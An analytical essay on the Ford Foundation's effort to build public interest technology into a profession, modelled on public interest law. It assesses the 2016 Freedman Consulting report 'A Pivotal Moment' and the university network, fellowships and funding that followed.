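# The Ford Foundation's public interest technology strategy and the 2016 report "A Pivotal Moment"

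## What is public interest technology, and why did Ford model it on public interest law?

Public interest technology is work that uses technical expertise to benefit the public and to inform how societies design, use and govern technology. A public interest technologist might be an analyst who helps a city identify which buildings are most likely to catch fire, or a computer scientist who advises a civil liberties group on surveillance. The Ford Foundation, a New York grant-maker with an endowment of about $16 billion, promoted the name and in the 2010s set out to turn the work into a profession. Foundations call this field-building, which means funding the training, jobs, organisations and shared identity that a profession needs, as well as single projects. Ford had done this for public interest law in the 1960s and 1970s, and it used that experience as its model.

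Nobody has settled who counts as a technologist. *A Pivotal Moment* (2016), Freedman Consulting's report listing 26 things foundations could fund, uses the term for programmers, data scientists, technology policy experts and heads of organisations. Some of the people Freedman interviewed found that too narrow, and others found it too broad to mean anything. The Ford Foundation now also includes artists, activists and members of the communities where a technology is used. In a popular introduction to the subject, Ford treats "civic tech" and "technology for social justice" as other names for public interest technology. Some public interest technologists help governments and charities use technology well, while others scrutinise technology itself, which under Ford's current definition can mean asking whether a system should exist at all.

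### The shortage Ford reported in 2013

Anne-Marie Slaughter, who heads the think tank New America, and Darren Walker, then Ford's president, write in their *Afterword* to the book *Power to the Public* that in 2013 Ford was "struggling and failing" to find enough suitable technologists to work with its grantees. Ford and the MacArthur Foundation, another large American grant-maker, hired Freedman Consulting, a Washington policy consultancy, to study the supply of technical talent. The firm produced *A Future of Failure*, and Nextgov reported its release that December in *Government's IT Skills Shortage Points to a Future of Failure* (2013).

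Freedman interviewed dozens of officials, scholars, executives, foundation staff and non-profit leaders, and quoted them anonymously. At the time, HealthCare.gov, the federal health insurance site, had just malfunctioned badly at its launch, and revelations about mass surveillance by the National Security Agency were in the news. Most interviewees described a severe shortage of technical people in government and civil society. They worried that agencies without such people bought poor systems and ran services inefficiently. They also worried that the shortage gave lobbyists power, because legislators with no experts of their own had to rely on them. As one scholar put it, "everyone who explains technology to a staffer has a dog in the race."

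Freedman described a career as a talent pipeline with five stages: interest, skills, recruitment, deployment and retention. Interviewees saw problems at every stage and named pay most often. Federal survey data for 2008 in the same report show that 70 per cent of people with degrees in computer and mathematical sciences worked for companies, about 8 per cent for federal, state or local government and 5 per cent for non-profits. Interviewees also complained of hostile office cultures and said careers stalled because there were no senior technologists to act as mentors.

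This evidence is testimony, a fair amount of it from people who ran the kind of organisation that wanted to hire technologists. It is also mixed. One scholar and former policymaker spoke of an "oversupply" of students who wanted this work but could not find a place, because civil society groups had no money to train anyone. Another scholar noted that two digital rights groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, drew many applications when they advertised technical posts. By these accounts, paid jobs were scarce, and training more people would mostly add to the number of applicants. One interviewee from the private sector called bringing more technologists into government "a fool's errand" and wanted them to build things outside it.

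On 11 February 2015 the Ford, Knight, MacArthur, Mozilla and Open Society foundations launched NetGain, a partnership on the internet and the public interest. Ford Foundation's *Leading foundations join together to launch initiative* puts the five foundations' existing spending on internet and technology issues at around $50 million a year. The partners agreed on six principles, covering matters such as affordable access, privacy and the training of leaders, and chose public interest technology as their first topic. A year later they released their first report, *A Pivotal Moment*, together with $18 million in grants. According to Open Society Foundations' *Five Major Foundations Announce Groundbreaking Plans to Develop Public Interest Technologists*, the five had agreed on $1.25 million of this collectively and had given the rest individually.

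The two Freedman reports have different sponsors. Ford and MacArthur supported the 2013 report, *A Future of Failure*, as a footnote in *A Pivotal Moment* correctly states, while *A Pivotal Moment* itself came out of NetGain. Slaughter and Walker mistakenly write that the NetGain foundations commissioned *A Future of Failure*, which was published fourteen months before NetGain existed. Ford Foundation's *The technology deficit* records that New America and a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were holding an event about it by April 2014. Ford and MacArthur therefore had a diagnosis before the partnership began, and the other three foundations joined them in acting on it.

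### What Ford did for public interest law

Slaughter and Walker both trained as international lawyers when public interest law was becoming a normal part of a good American law school. They write that they quickly saw an analogy with technology, "even if an imperfect one". Public interest law is legal work for people and causes that the market for lawyers underserves. A tenant facing eviction may be unable to afford a lawyer. If a company overcharges a million customers by five dollars each, they could afford a lawsuit together, but no single customer has a reason to pay for one.

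Public interest law existed before Ford took it up. Legal aid societies had helped immigrants since the late 1800s, and the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund went to court to establish rights, most famously in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case against school segregation. Freedman Consulting's memo *Here to There* covers what Ford added from the late 1960s. Ford Foundation's *Building a new field of Public Interest Technology* notes that Ford commissioned the memo, which compares public interest law and public interest technology.

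Ford began by creating organisations. Its first grant set up the Mexican American Legal Defense and Educational Fund in 1968. The fund has depended mainly on Ford, according to *Trial by fire* (2018), a study of their relationship. Ford also founded the Native American Rights Fund and helped found six groups, each representing a different ethnic minority. In *Rights into Action*, Hershkoff and Hollander describe a mix of seed grants, core support and capacity-building grants, which let an organisation hire lawyers and keep them between cases.

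At the same time, Ford worked on the supply of lawyers. It founded the Council on Legal Education for Professional Responsibility, which pressed law schools to prepare students for public interest work. Ford also paid for clinics, where students work on real cases under supervision. Jeanne Charn and Jeffrey Selbin, two law professors whom Freedman cites, call Ford's support the "catalyst" for clinical programmes. Ford also funded pilot legal aid schemes, which served as a model for the federal Legal Services Program, part of President Johnson's War on Poverty. Several of the people who led the pilots went on to develop the federal programme.

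Ford also financed three books about the field: *The Public Interest Law Firm*, *Balancing the Scales of Justice* and *Public Interest Law: An Economic and Institutional Analysis*. Together they surveyed the existing organisations, made the economic case for subsidising them and suggested how they could pay their way. The legal scholar Louise Trubek credits the books with giving the field a vision and a business plan. Freedman draws its first lesson for technology, the power of planning, from them, but their dates fit that lesson poorly. The first appeared in 1973, and the economic analysis, published in 1978, rests on a 1975 survey of organisations that were already operating. The books may well have helped the field to explain and finance itself, but they cannot have been the plan on which Ford founded it.

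Much later, Ford helped bring in private firms by supporting the American Bar Association's Law Firm Pro Bono Project. Freedman dates Ford's support to the late 1980s, while Nielsen and Albiston (2006), in *The Organization of Public Interest Practice*, date the project itself to 1993. The project challenged large firms to commit 3 to 5 per cent of their billable hours to free work, and 138 firms had accepted by 2005. The bar association told Ford that the project had made free work a norm in larger firms, though it made this claim in a letter accompanying a grant proposal.

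### How much of the growth was Ford's doing?

Freedman Consulting describes the result as growth from about 92 public interest law centres at the time of the Ford-funded studies to over 1,000 by 2000. Nielsen and Albiston, the source of the second figure, warn against using it to show this elevenfold growth, which would otherwise support the case for field-building.

Nielsen and Albiston's figure of 1,032 organisations is a projection. They compiled a list of 4,588 organisations that might do public interest law, drew 1,200 at random and found that 270, or 22.5 per cent, met their definition. They then applied that rate to the full list. The 1975 survey identified 86 firms but was not meant to find them all, so Nielsen and Albiston say it cannot serve as a baseline for growth. The definitions also differ. The 1975 survey covered firms that used mainly legal tools, while Nielsen and Albiston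 included any voluntary organisation that worked for the benefit of outsiders, employed at least one lawyer part-time and did some work before courts or tribunals. One in ten of their organisations spent less than a fifth of its effort on legal work, and no firm in the 1975 survey spent so little. The field surely grew, but by an unknown amount.

Ford's share in the growth of public interest law depends on the period, but it looks very large for the first few years. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Invents Advocacy Philanthropy*, a critical account, cites a 1975 survey of 86 groups by the Council for Public Interest Law, which Ford created. About 70 per cent of the groups had started between 1969 and 1974. They had received $61 million from donors over those years, more than half of it from Ford. These figures are fairly solid, though a political opponent may be as keen as a supporter to exaggerate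 Ford's influence. The Cato Institute's *Ford Foundation Modern American Law School*, by a libertarian writer, also credits Ford with key backing for public interest law and law school clinics.

According to Nielsen and Albiston, foundations supplied 42 per cent of public interest law organisations' income in 1975 and 21 per cent in 2004, while the share from federal, state and local government rose from 9 per cent to 49 per cent. Budgets rose a great deal, so the foundations' smaller share was not necessarily a smaller sum. The number of American lawyers also roughly doubled between 1980 and 2000, to just over a million. Ford's opponents founded some of the new organisations. Ann Southworth, in *Conservative Lawyers and the Contest Over the Meaning of "Public Interest Law"*, traces how conservative and libertarian lawyers copied the public interest law model for their own ends.

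I would not want to push this too far against Ford, a reader might say, and there is something in that.

Ford was indirectly responsible for part of the government funding, through the pilot schemes that fed into the federal programme. By its own count, it had supported this kind of work for more than forty years (Ford Foundation, 2000). Most likely, Ford paid for much of the first wave, and governments and a growing profession then expanded the field to a size no foundation would have financed. But from 1996, groups that took money from the Legal Services Corporation, the main federal funder, could not bring class actions, lobby or challenge welfare reform.

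### How well does the comparison hold?

Freedman wrote *Here to There* after *A Pivotal Moment*, when foundations were already citing public interest law as a precedent, so the memo examines a choice Ford had largely made. It is frank for a commissioned paper, listing six parallels and seven differences between public interest law and public interest technology.

Three of the parallels (a lack of diversity, a wish for meaningful work and a need that runs across many subjects) would apply to many professions, so they do little to single out law. The other three matter more. On momentum, Freedman Consulting compares the "groundswell of energy" of the civil rights years with a "growing public curiosity" about technology in the 2010s, but curiosity is much weaker than a mass movement with clients and causes ready for court. Both fields also need funding that outlasts the first grants, and Freedman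 advises technologists to seek it from several sources. In law, the largest source turned out to be government, and no equivalent of the Legal Services Corporation was in prospect for technology.

The market failure parallel covers two different problems. In law, the people who needed help could not pay for it, so Ford paid on their behalf. In technology, according to Freedman, the market does not supply enough public interest technologists. If this is because charities and agencies cannot fund the posts, as some of the 2013 interviewees thought, the law precedent fits well and supports paying for jobs and organisations. If there are too few willing people with the right skills, Ford's law school programmes are the closer precedent.

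The most damaging difference is that technologists lack a licence or an agreed identity. Lawyers have a degree and have passed an exam, but no association or standard test certifies technologists, who had also not agreed on what working for the public interest meant. Ford could therefore reach lawyers through existing institutions, such as the bar association with its pro bono challenge. Freedman proposes more strategic planning to "codify a communal understanding" of the field, but this is a weak remedy because in law the shared identity existed before the planning documents. Slaughter and Walker later went further and proposed licensing public interest technologists.

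Schooling raises a similar difficulty. Nearly all future lawyers attend law school, where a clinic can reach them before they choose a career, but technologists learn at universities, on the job or by themselves. Freedman still recommends that foundations "target education" through measures such as fellowships and internships, which would reach university-trained technologists but miss many who learned elsewhere.

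Freedman also points to the scarcity of independent organisations, naming Code for America, a non-profit that works with governments on their technology, as one of very few. The memo exaggerates the contrast with law. It says nearly 100 public interest law organisations existed before Ford's investment, but it cites the same page of the same article for that claim as for the 92 centres of the 1970s. If 70 per cent of the groups in the 1975 survey dated from 1969 or later, only about two dozen of them can have been older than Ford's main grants, so law also had few such organisations before funders supported them. Freedman leaves open whether the independent model suits technology at all, and that doubt is harder to dismiss, because so much of the work has to happen inside government departments.

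The claim that lawyers deal with justice every day, while technologists can ignore it in their work, seems exaggerated. Nielsen and Albiston describe private legal practice as a business that has to make a profit, and a lawyer who drafts leases can ignore justice as easily as a programmer can. The memo leaves out a more serious difference, which is that a public interest lawyer can take a company or an agency to court and make it respond. A technologist who finds a fault in the same company's software can publish it, brief a regulator or pass it to a lawyer, but has no comparable power to make the company respond.

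Freedman's boldest suggestion is to copy pro bono work by having technology companies lend staff and money to the field. This could work well for a city that needs a better benefits website, but it is an odd fit for scrutinising technology. The 2013 interviewees wanted independent experts because policymakers relied too heavily on the industry's own.

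## What did "A Pivotal Moment" find and recommend?

Five people at Freedman Consulting wrote *A Pivotal Moment*. Tom Freedman, the firm's president, had been a senior adviser to President Clinton, and Alexander Hart had been a lead author of the 2013 report on the same shortage. The team interviewed 60 people, mostly at American organisations, did background research and scanned media coverage. They asked each person to name existing programmes, explain what made them succeed or fail, and pick the most promising ways to bring technologists into government and civil society. The interviewees included Jennifer Pahlka, who founded Code for America, and Christopher Soghoian, the principal technologist of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). An appendix names all the interviewees, but the text quotes them only by role, such as "scholar" or "government practitioner", so readers cannot tell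 who made each proposal.

### The diagnosis

Freedman describes a "stubborn cycle" of inadequate supply, "misarticulated demand" and an inefficient marketplace. On supply, interviewees said that schools introduced too few children to computer science and that hardly any universities taught technology together with policy. On demand, they said that organisations often could not explain what they needed. One technologist familiar with a fellowship programme thought many of its host organisations needed someone to connect technology with policy more than they needed a programmer. A government practitioner used to joke that the office's job descriptions included horse-shoeing and buggy-making. The marketplace was inefficient because employers and technologists had no obvious place to find each other. One technologist complained that public interest work was "not a category on Monster.com", the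 job site.

The interviews support some parts of this diagnosis much more than others. "The pipeline is empty. It's dry," said one technologist, whose organisation had no budget for interns. But a government practitioner had seen "significant growth" in the number of people who could do the work, "though maybe not a growth in positions". Another found no limit to the number of people who wanted to work on society's hard problems, but said they lost interest when they saw how dull the advertised jobs sounded. A scholar warned that agencies offering internships would probably get more student applicants than they could use. The Knight-Mozilla OpenNews fellowship, which puts technologists in newsrooms, received 417 applications for six places in one year. This is the only recruitment figure of its kind that Freedman gives. It suggests that people will apply for an attractive paid post, although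 not every applicant is suitable and a newsroom fellowship carries more prestige than a post in a city's IT department.

Freedman also draws five themes from the interviews. Many interviewees called this a pivotal moment, and some thought the failed launch of HealthCare.gov had made the public notice how badly government needed to change. They saw talent as the key to many other problems facing agencies and charities. They wanted a more diverse field, which would be hard to build from the existing school system. In 2014, no black student in 12 states took the Advanced Placement exam in computer science, a test for secondary school pupils. They also wanted to change the culture in offices, one of which, an advocate found, still used computers with floppy drives. The last theme was leadership. A government practitioner said that none of the recent progress would be happening without President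 Obama's enthusiasm for technology.

The people foundations were supposed to recruit fall into four overlapping types. Computer scientists, designers, engineers and data scientists build things. Leaders, such as a city's chief innovation officer, manage projects and buy technology. Policy experts do research, draft laws and run campaigns, and may never write code at work. Advocates and activists promote the field itself and try to bring more technologists into it. These jobs are very different, but Freedman rarely specifies which of them a proposal would fill. A coding class for twelve-year-olds might eventually produce an engineer for a city government, but it would not help a civil liberties group with a surveillance bill this year.

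### The 26 interventions

Freedman lists 26 "interventions" that foundations could fund. The main text groups them by pipeline stage, with five for interest, five for skills, seven for recruitment, five for deployment and four for retention. An appendix sorts them by whether they affect the supply of technologists, the demand for them or the marketplace between the two. It also estimates whether a foundation could put each into practice in the short term (within about a year), mid term (two to five years) or long term (after about five years). The table follows the appendix and italicizes the eight ideas that interviewees commonly raised.

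| | Short term (7) | Mid term (15) | Long term (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supply (13)** | *Fellowships*; *recruitment through networking and partnerships*; boot camps; mentorships | *School computer science curricula*; *interdisciplinary university curricula*; *management and communications training*; digital inclusion; student incentives; internships; online learning; teacher training | Better incentives for university faculty |
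| **Demand (7)** | *Publicising successes*; better job descriptions | *Innovation teams*; *software and hardware*; conferences and alliances; credentials | Promoting good workplace practices |
| **Marketplace (6)** | Technology consulting | Online job board; placement agency; reform of grantmaking | Tours of service in government or charities; contracting reform |

Half of the proposals aim to increase supply, which is odd because many interviewees said that people were willing to do the work but there were too few jobs. The categories exaggerate the imbalance a little. Fellowships count as supply, although each one is a paid position, and grantmaking reform counts as marketplace, although its main purpose is to give organisations money for staff. If both moved to demand, supply would still be the largest category, with 12 proposals, compared with 9 for demand and 5 for marketplace.

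The timeframes can also mislead, because they refer to when a foundation could introduce an idea, and the results might take far longer. One advocate wanted computing lessons to begin before high school, at around ages 10 to 13, so the first pupils to take a "mid-term" curriculum would be looking for work about a decade later. Freedman is also not quite consistent about the timeframes. The appendix lists better job descriptions as a short-term idea, but the main text lists them as a mid-term one, and its totals for the three timeframes are 6, 16 and 4.

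Only four of the ideas were new (boot camps, the job board, faculty incentives and contracting reform). The others already existed, at least as pilots or advanced plans. Freedman suggests that the eight common ideas may show where a funder could find broad support, but gives no counts. The interviewers did not ask every person about every idea, so the list reflects what came up in conversation and is a poor guide to how the interviewees would have ranked all 26.

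### Courses, fellowships and core funding

Interdisciplinary university courses would produce people who understand both technology and policy. They are needed because, as one scholar told Freedman, technology "cannot be applied like a wrench at the end of a policy process". Foundations could offer small grants for departments to teach together, and could run seminars to win over university leaders. The clearest example is a semester-long course on privacy that Georgetown's law school and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began in spring 2015. Law students and engineers studied the technical and legal sides of privacy and drafted model state privacy laws. They met at MIT for the first class and then worked by video link.

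Universities have reasons to avoid such courses. Departments that teach together have to share the revenue, so each has a reason to build its own version. Some also promote young academics only if they publish in a fixed list of journals, which discourages work across disciplines. One technologist said that the professors who knew most about technology policy had been "very inconsistent about putting out people like them". The Georgetown course was too new to judge, and Freedman doesn't report where students of the older programmes ended up. There may also not be enough jobs for them. A scholar who combined sociology with technical knowledge saw few openings for people with that background. Another proposed starting five to ten doctoral programmes at once, because a single programme creates no market for its graduates, but that market was largely for more university teachers.

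Fellowships come closer to creating jobs. A foundation pays for a technologist to spend a fixed period inside an organisation that could not afford to hire one or would not know how to recruit one. Freedman's first example is the Ford-Mozilla Open Web Fellows programme, which placed people for ten months at advocacy groups such as the ACLU and Amnesty International. Ford gave Mozilla $3.39 million to create it in 2015, according to Inside Philanthropy's *A Force for Good*. Code for America sends its fellows to local governments. In San Francisco it worked with the human services agency on Promptly, a text-message system meant to stop people losing their food stamps without knowing it.

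Interviewees doubted how much a short placement could achieve. A philanthropic leader thought six months far too short, and a government practitioner wanted two years. Another practitioner did not know whether fellows' projects succeeded and thought that someone should find out. One advocate called fellowships "a workaround", useful as the first step in recruiting, and others hoped that organisations would eventually hire technologists without them. On that view, a good test of a fellowship is how many fellows stay in the field, but Freedman does not give this figure for any of its five model programmes. It gives one only for Education Pioneers, a scheme for future leaders in education, where 70 per cent of fellows continued to work in that sector. One of the five models, a CODE2040 residency, helps black and Latino entrepreneurs to build businesses rather than placing technologists in public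 service.

Grantmaking reform may be the strongest of these three ideas because it would pay for lasting jobs, though it is not among the eight common ideas. Freedman proposes that foundations give more core funding, which organisations can spend on salaries and running costs, and commit it for longer. One advocate who recruited at job fairs could not promise candidates that the organisation would exist in five years. Another wanted a foundation to provide "a million dollars for 10 years" to help attract hires. Another suggestion was that foundations pay ten people's full salaries each year and place them with partner organisations. The entry profiles no foundation that already worked this way, although the main text labels the idea an existing one. Ford had set a precedent with its core support for public interest law groups, which let them keep lawyers between cases.

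A funder that commits for ten years needs to know whether its money is doing any good. The interviewees had more complaints about evaluation than proposals for improving it. One technologist said that funders still wanted "a quantitative evaluation of a qualitative process". Another said that government officials avoided evaluating programmes for fear of proving that they did not work. Freedman recommends consistent, outcome-based evaluation that is flexible enough to allow experiments, but does not explain how a foundation would manage both.

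### Do the figures show a shortage?

A researcher measuring a shortage would want to know how many posts are vacant, how long they stay open and how many qualified people apply. Freedman concedes that counting technologists is difficult and uses indirect figures, several of them from surveys of non-profits.

The most striking figure in *A Pivotal Moment* is that 60 per cent of 10,500 non-profits called lack of knowledge their greatest barrier to adopting new technology. It is cited second-hand from Boles's social work journal article, *Technology's Role in the Nonprofit Sector*. Theiginal source, TechSoup Global's *Global Survey Reveals Why NGOs Are Moving IT to the Cloud* (2012), shows that the question was much narrower. Respondents in 88 countries were naming barriers to greater use of cloud computing, which means software and storage supplied over the internet. Ninety per cent of them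 already used at least one such service, though some did not realise it. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nonprofits Are Excited and Confused About Cloud Computing*, only 24 per cent reported using cloud-based web conferencing, but 55 per cent used Skype or another named product of that kind. Freedman mentions cloud computing as an example and infers that non-profits need more technologists, but a short guide to cloud services might have helped many of them as much.

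Freedman also reports that non-profits spent 4.2 per cent of their budgets on technology. The figure's origin is uncertain, because Freedman cites a 2012 report on non-profit data, while Boles credits "less than 4.2%" to a 2010 survey by Johns Hopkins University. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Average Nonprofit Spends 3.2% of Budget on Technology, Report Says* (2014) gave a newer, lower estimate of 3.2 per cent, from a survey of 781 organisations. Freedman concludes that companies spend a larger share of their budgets but does not give that share. The conclusion is probably right, since a later study, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *5 Key Findings From Our Nonprofit Technology Survey*, found that most non-profits spent less than 3 per cent, against nearly 6 per cent for companies. But low spending may mean either that charities cannot afford technologists or that they need less technology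 than companies do.

The evidence on pay is stronger. In a 2013 survey that Freedman cites, 32 per cent of non-profits said their greatest problem in keeping staff was being unable to pay competitively. The question covered all staff, but technologists are probably harder to keep than most, because workers in the technology industry earned $100,400 on average in 2014, about twice the private-sector average. This agrees with what interviewees said in both of the firm's studies. The obvious remedy is higher salaries. "A Pivotal Moment" does not list them as a separate intervention, though loan forgiveness, fellowships and core funding would all help.

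Boles also reports more direct evidence, which Freedman left out. In the Johns Hopkins survey, two-thirds of respondents had no in-house IT staff, and in a 2009 survey half of non-profits reported a shortage of such staff. These figures are at least about people, though someone who maintains a charity's computers is not necessarily a public interest technologist. The Johns Hopkins researchers also found encouraging signs. In Pro Bono Australia's *NFPs and the Information Revolution* (2010), 88 per cent of the organisations said they used information technology in many or all aspects of their work. Non-profits seem to have been using technology widely with too few people to look after it. That is a real problem, but a less severe one than the "game over" that a philanthropic leader predicted for organisations without technical talent.

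### Sponsors, omissions and early reactions

Nine of the 60 interviewees worked for the Ford, MacArthur, Knight, Mozilla, Open Society or Hewlett foundations, and Freedman acknowledges that staff from these foundations "informed the shape and direction of this research". Other interviewees ran programmes that the report presents as models, including Black Girls Code, Boston's New Urban Mechanics and Code for America. Three interviewees came from Code for America, which also received one of five joint grants of $250,000 that the NetGain partners announced with the report, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Grant Makers Seek a More Web-Savvy Nonprofit World* (2016). These ties make the interviewees' praise for existing programmes less informative, though they are not improper, since the people who know a small field best tend to run its programmes and take its grants. The report's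 "impact" entries are little help in judging the programmes, because nearly all of them cite the programme's own website. The entry for Black Girls Code is a goal of introducing a million girls to coding by 2040.

"A Pivotal Moment" does not estimate what any of its 26 interventions would cost or how many technologists each would produce, and Freedman does not rank them by effect. A foundation therefore could not tell from the report whether mentorships or a job board would do more good. On cost, the report says only that short-term ideas often need fewer resources. A scholar claimed "really strong evidence" for mentorships, but the entry cites no study.

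Interviewees disagreed about terms. Some thought "technologist" was too broad and worried that funders would not know which skills to support. Some also disliked "pipeline", because people enter this work at different ages and from different careers. Freedman accepts that a better metaphor may be needed but keeps "pipeline".

In an opening letter, Freedman calls the report a "compendium" of interviewees' ideas. Some people had complained that it left out interventions and others that it was too long, and the firm replies, "We think both views are right." Foundations would have to narrow down the choices themselves. This is a fair defence of a long list, but a weaker defence of the overview, which is presented as "one possible approach to consider" but describes two. Each foundation could work on the problem within its own field, or all of them could follow a coordinated strategy. The interviews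 supported both.

The foundations' publicity simplified the diagnosis. Eric Sears, a MacArthur programme officer and one of the interviewees, signed NetGain's summary of the Freedman Consulting report. The summary blames a lack of technologists "working or interested in joining public interest fields", although several interviewees had described plenty of interest. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's news story on the day of release highlighted school computing classes, online learning and boot camps, all of which concern the supply of technologists.

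That October, the technologist Sumana Harihareswara (2016) responded more warmly and in more detail in *How Do We Encourage Technologists in the Public Interest?*. Harihareswara was glad to find specific proposals in place of "vague 'let's grow the pipeline' stuff", and recommended the report to anyone with influence over grants and to people already in the field who wanted to see where their own work fitted. The missing prices hardly matter for that second use.

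## What did Ford build afterwards, and did a profession form?

The Ford Foundation says it has committed more than $100 million to public interest technology since 2016. The largest known part is the Public Interest Technology Catalyst Fund, which had $50 million to spend from 2020 to 2022. Ford Foundation's *U.S. and International Strategy* gives the technology programme's regular budget as $14 million a year. The Catalyst Fund added an average of nearly $17 million a year, more than doubling what the programme could spend in those three years.

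Ford took the money from its reserves in 2019 and meant to invest it alongside other donors, according to InfluenceWatch's *Public Interest Technology Catalyst Fund*, an entry on a website critical of left-leaning foundations. Jenny Toomey, the fund's director, has said the announcement helped mobilise more than $150 million from other foundations, though some of them would probably have spent money on technology anyway. Ford also hired a communications firm, Spitfire Strategies, to find more donors. Spitfire's *Public Interest Technology* describes a meeting with a dozen other foundations in early 2021 and interviews with company executives about what kept them from adopting the idea.

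The $100 million figure is hard to check because Ford does not list the grants behind it and defines the field broadly. Adjusted for inflation, it is probably less than Ford spent on public interest law. The groups in the 1975 survey had received more than $30 million from Ford in about six years, or over $200 million at today's prices.

### A network of universities

Ford's main partner was New America, the think tank that Slaughter heads. Slaughter proposed a programme there after reading Freedman's findings, and Ford gave what Inside Philanthropy calls "substantial core support". New America's team helped governments and non-profits deliver services. According to Siegel Family Endowment's *Public Interest Technology University Network* (2023), a funder's case study, the team also worked with computer scientists, information scholars and political scientists on a definition of the field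 that universities could accept.

The 2018 study *Building the Future* drew on interviews with 17 academics and practitioners. According to the Ford Foundation's summary, they said that one of the main things holding the field back was that academics had not agreed on its definition, aims or principles. The sample was small, but Ford acted on the finding quickly. In March 2019 it launched the Public Interest Technology University Network (PIT-UN) with New America, the Hewlett Foundation and 21 colleges and universities, according to its announcement, *Higher education, philanthropy and public policy sectors unite in new push*. The 2018 study probably influenced the network more than "A Pivotal Moment" did, because university courses were one of 26 ideas in the earlier report and almost the only subject of the later one.

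PIT-UN gives members grants for new courses, research and practical training, and tries to change how universities work. Andreen Soley, its director at the time of the case study, told Siegel Family Endowment that "faculty members were already doing the work" but got little help from their institutions. Soley's team went to presidents and provosts because only they could get a course listed in several departments, share out the income from it, or make this kind of work count towards tenure. Academics had described the same obstacles to Freedman in 2016.

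University promotion criteria have been hard to change. PIT-UN's *Our Impact* describes a workshop at the network's 2025 summit on how these criteria "could better align" with its goals, which suggests that many still did not. McNealy (2026) interviewed the network's funders and staff at its member institutions about university policy, and recommended changes for administrators and funders.

Membership nevertheless grew quickly, from 36 institutions in February 2020 (New America, 2020) to 63 by autumn 2023. PIT-UN then stopped admitting new members until 2025 to give itself time to organise existing ones into regional and subject groups. By early 2026 it was taking applications again and asking existing members to recommit. The PIT-UN terms for 2026–27 require a signature from a university leader, but the duties are light, including two online meetings a year, an online policy workshop and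 one person in a working group. PIT-UN does not appear to have published a newer total than 63, so outsiders cannot tell whether the network is still growing.

PIT-UN's main grants have shrunk. The network announced $3.1 million at its first annual meeting, in October 2019. PIT-UN's *Member Funding Grants* lists $2.3 million for 18 grantees in 2023 and just over $1.3 million for 13 projects in 2024. The 2024 round was less than half the size of the first, though the network was three times as large. The most likely explanation is that the Catalyst Fund's three years had ended. Hewlett may also be leaving a funding gap. Hewlett Foundation's *New Venture Fund* (2023) records a 36-month, $1 million grant to the network in September 2023, and that term has now ended.

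In 2026 PIT-UN offered members between $15,000 and $18,000 to hold a "PITathon", where students and local people design a response to a problem the local people have chosen. PIT-UN's call for proposals, *The Future PIT Workforce* (2026), describes this as the scheme's fifth year, so the small grants already ran alongside the large ones and did not replace them.

The network has also moved from New America to the New Venture Fund, a charity that holds money and signs contracts for other people's projects. New America hosted the network and announced its grants, but the New Venture Fund held the money from the beginning. Ford Foundation's *Public Interest Technology Universities Network Small Grants Fund* (2019) records that Ford approved $500,000 for the small grants fund in April 2019 and paid it to the New Venture Fund. PIT-UN now calls itself a project of the New Venture Fund. It held its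 2026 summit in Los Angeles on 14 October, and its *Registration* (2026) gives a postal address in the fund's building in Washington.

### Fellowships and spells in government

Ford's best-known fellowship, the Ford-Mozilla Open Web Fellows programme, began before "A Pivotal Moment". Ford renewed it in 2018 with $1.5 million, less than half of the original grant. Ford also promotes the Just Tech Fellowship, which supports scholars, artists and journalists who study technology's effects on society. This is quite different from the placements Freedman had in mind. Code for America's Community Fellowship also differs, because it trains local residents to work with their own governments.

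The Tech Talent Project comes closest to offering the short spells in public service that Freedman called "tours of service". Former technology leaders from the Obama and Trump administrations founded it in 2017 to help the federal government recruit people like themselves. Ford also promotes US Digital Response, which sends experienced volunteers to governments in a crisis. These volunteers can quickly repair an overloaded benefits website, but they don't create jobs that people could build careers on.

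Freedman's memo on law had suggested that technology companies lend their staff, as law firms do. Clarice Chan of Microsoft took leave to serve as a White House Presidential Innovation Fellow, then made the case for lending staff in *Corporate Civic Responsibility*, a paper produced with Ford and the Tech Talent Project. Her main argument is that companies' employees return knowing how government works. That may well persuade employers, but it also means the government loses those employees when they return to their companies.

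Most of these programmes resemble something in "A Pivotal Moment", but this is only weak evidence that the report caused them, because almost any sensible programme would have matched one of the 26 ideas on its list. Ford says that it and other foundations have supported placing talent in public agencies for over two decades.

Ford's list of its main programmes has no school computing curriculum, teacher training or boot camp, although these were a large part of the 2016 proposals for increasing supply. Other foundations may have paid for them, but Ford concentrated on universities and on adults with some expertise. Freedman's job board appeared in scattered form. PIT-UN keeps a list of job boards run by others, and All Tech Is Human, a group founded in 2018, runs its own board and a mentoring scheme.

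Core funding, perhaps the most promising of the 2016 ideas, did better. *Technology and Society* (Ford Foundation, 2021) reports that by January 2021 Ford's technology programme had 27 grantees and a $38 million budget in BUILD, the foundation's scheme for longer, more flexible grants. That is about $1.4 million per grantee, enough to pay several salaries for some years. But Ford ran BUILD across all its programmes, so it was hardly a response to Freedman.

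### Did the graduates find jobs?

When PIT-UN began, its members promised to supply data on whether the network's methods worked. They also promised to look for ways to support graduates who could not afford to take public interest jobs (Friedman, 2019, *Colleges Form Network to Support Public Interest Tech*).

Seven years later, neither PIT-UN nor Ford seems to have published the number of graduates or how many of them work in the field. In a case study, Siegel Family Endowment reports grants of over $15 million for more than 145 projects. It says that one sign of success the network's leaders look for is students starting to call themselves public interest technologists and seeking such careers. The case study gives no figures for this, though a survey of recent graduates could measure it fairly cheaply.

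The best available figures come from a careers month that six universities ran in October 2023. New America's *The Public Interest Technology University Network* reports that the event reached nearly 1,400 students and over 150 employers, or about nine students for every employer. Nobody has said how many students were hired. Some of Freedman's interviewees complained that willing people outnumbered jobs, and the ratio is consistent with that, though careers fairs also attract many students who are only browsing.

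Parthsarathy and Burkett (2025) come closest to an independent study of such courses. They surveyed 82 programmes that teach students to analyse science and technology with the tools of the humanities and social sciences, and interviewed 79 staff, students and alumni for six case studies. They found that the programmes shared an ethos and methods despite very different subjects and audiences. But many of these programmes are unconnected to PIT-UN, so the study can't be used to evaluate the network.

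Government demand for public interest technologists has become harder to predict. In March 2025 the Trump administration closed 18F, a team of technologists who built and repaired digital services for federal agencies. Losing a prominent employer must have hurt the field, but there is little evidence on how many posts disappeared across government or where the people who held them went.

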